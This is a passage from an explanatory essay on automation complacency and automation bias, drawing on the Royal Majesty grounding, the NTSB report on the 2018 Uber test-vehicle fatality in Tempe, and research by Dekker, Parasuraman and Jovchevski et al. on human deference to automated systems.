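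The officers had good reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for years, but they should have checked it more, even given what they knew at the time. An officer plotting the hourly position could easily read both receivers, so comparing them would have taken very little effort. Suppose the GPS failed unnoticed on only one voyage in 1,000, and comparing it with Loran-C would catch 90% of such failures. With $7 million at stake, the comparison would be worth up to $6,300 per voyage.

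### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's operator had a few seconds to notice the problem, compared with more than a day for the officers of the *Royal Majesty*.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

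The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had designed it to wait one second at this point while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second, and the alert it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to use.

The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian throughout those 5.6 seconds, and the street lighting was good enough to see her. The car was coming out of a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her immediately. But the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

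The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car showed she had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity at that time.

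Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made logging easier and the change let it run more cars. A second person could have seen the first one using a phone.

Managers could check the camera's recordings but seldom did. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for good performance.

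Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency" as a contributing factor, and called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so looking away would have seemed safer with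 every uneventful trip.

This case only partly resembles the laboratory experiments, because the operator chose her distraction, while people in the experiments miss failures because they have other assigned tasks. The 18 other cases suggest that the problem went beyond one careless person, but we can't tell how common it was without knowing how many operators' recordings the managers checked. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

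### Whether complacency explains an accident

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to using complacency as an explanation. If an investigator says that an officer missed a warning because he was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that he missed it, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that researchers define complacency with other broad terms, such as overconfidence or a lack of vigilance, when they should break it down into measurable processes. Without such processes, no observation could prove the explanation wrong.

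Hindsight makes the problem worse because investigators know which of many signals mattered, so they can easily conclude that anyone paying attention would have noticed the one that did.

In *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended these three concepts against similar criticism from Dekker and his colleagues. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and ratings, separately from task performance, so predictions based on the concepts can be tested and could prove false.

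Bahner and colleagues' life-support experiment supports this reply, because students' earlier checking predicted whether they would follow a wrong diagnosis. A comparison group can also avoid circular reasoning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and others in which a checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. The difference is evidence that automation affected their decisions.

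Experimental evidence of complacency doesn't show that it caused a particular accident. On the *Royal Majesty*, most of the evidence about what the officers checked comes from their own testimony. In Tempe, the camera recorded where the operator was looking during the half hour before the crash, so investigators did not have to infer her inattention from the outcome.

The operator in Tempe was checking the road too little by Moray and Inagaki's standard of an optimal observer. At 44 mph, a car travels more than 300 feet in five seconds, so no sensible observer would look away for that long. The NTSB cites Moray and Inagaki's paper to support the idea that automation causes complacency, although they had warned against inferring complacency too readily.

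Even in Tempe, calling the operator complacent adds little to the fact that she was watching television. It is more informative to ask why this seemed safe to her and why nobody stopped her. The answers include the many uneventful trips, the lack of a second operator and the recordings that managers rarely watched. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is therefore strong against treating complacency as the final explanation of a crash, but weaker against treating it as a known hazard. Researchers had published experiments on poor monitoring of automation decades before Uber began its tests, so the company could have planned for it.

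### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, and the distinction helps in judging who is responsible for such errors. In weak automation bias, which they regard as a form of negligence, a person acts on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person has paid attention to the contrary evidence but defers to the machine as the better authority.

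Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise for the job could recognise the contradiction. If an unreasonable workload or poor design makes the evidence inaccessible, the person is not biased in this sense. The tiny letters on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver are a doubtful case because they were visible but easy to miss. The Loran-C position was much more clearly accessible.

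The chief officer's mistake about the first buoy looks like weak automation bias, because he did not confirm what the radar had picked up. The second officer's mistake is closer to the strong kind, because he knew he had not seen the second buoy and he heard the lookouts report lights. But he may never have realised what the lights meant, just as some students in the life-support experiments opened every relevant reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The distinction depends on what he was thinking, which investigators could not observe. Either way, he was wrong to give the captain a false report.

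The operator in Tempe did not look at the road, so hers would be a case of weak automation bias and, on this account, negligence. Uber's managers were negligent in much the same way, because they rarely looked at recordings that could show whether operators were watching the road. The operator and the managers can both be responsible, though the NTSB does not assign blame.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and others as evidence of strong automation bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's contrary recommendation. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38, about 7% of the 560, a wrong recommendation replaced a correct assessment. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as biased.

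But these errors don't prove bias, just as missed failures don't prove complacency, because the same sensible policy may have produced both the 29 improvements and the 38 mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues correctly answer that calibration does not depend on how confident the person is, but whether someone should follow the advice still depends on how accurate they are without it.

Their example of a loan officer makes a better case. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but an AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the system's data include too few people with this kind of income, but accepts the label because the system is usually right. Because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this output, accepting it is a mistake even if the applicant later defaults.

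Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference is especially troubling when lives or basic interests are at stake. An organisation keeps a person in the process to consider the reasons for and against each decision, and someone who defers because the system is usually right is not doing that. They accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check. But a person who must approve every output then adds little protection and may take the blame for errors they could not have caught.

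People can also defer to a system they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour well. They preferred to use the tools anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing, may be flagged as overprescribers and even risk losing their licences.

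Better information about the system's accuracy would do little to change these choices, because the people making them already doubt the system. An employer that demands a long justification for every override, but none for accepting the system's output, makes it safer for staff to defer to the system. The employer should then share responsibility for the errors staff make by following it.
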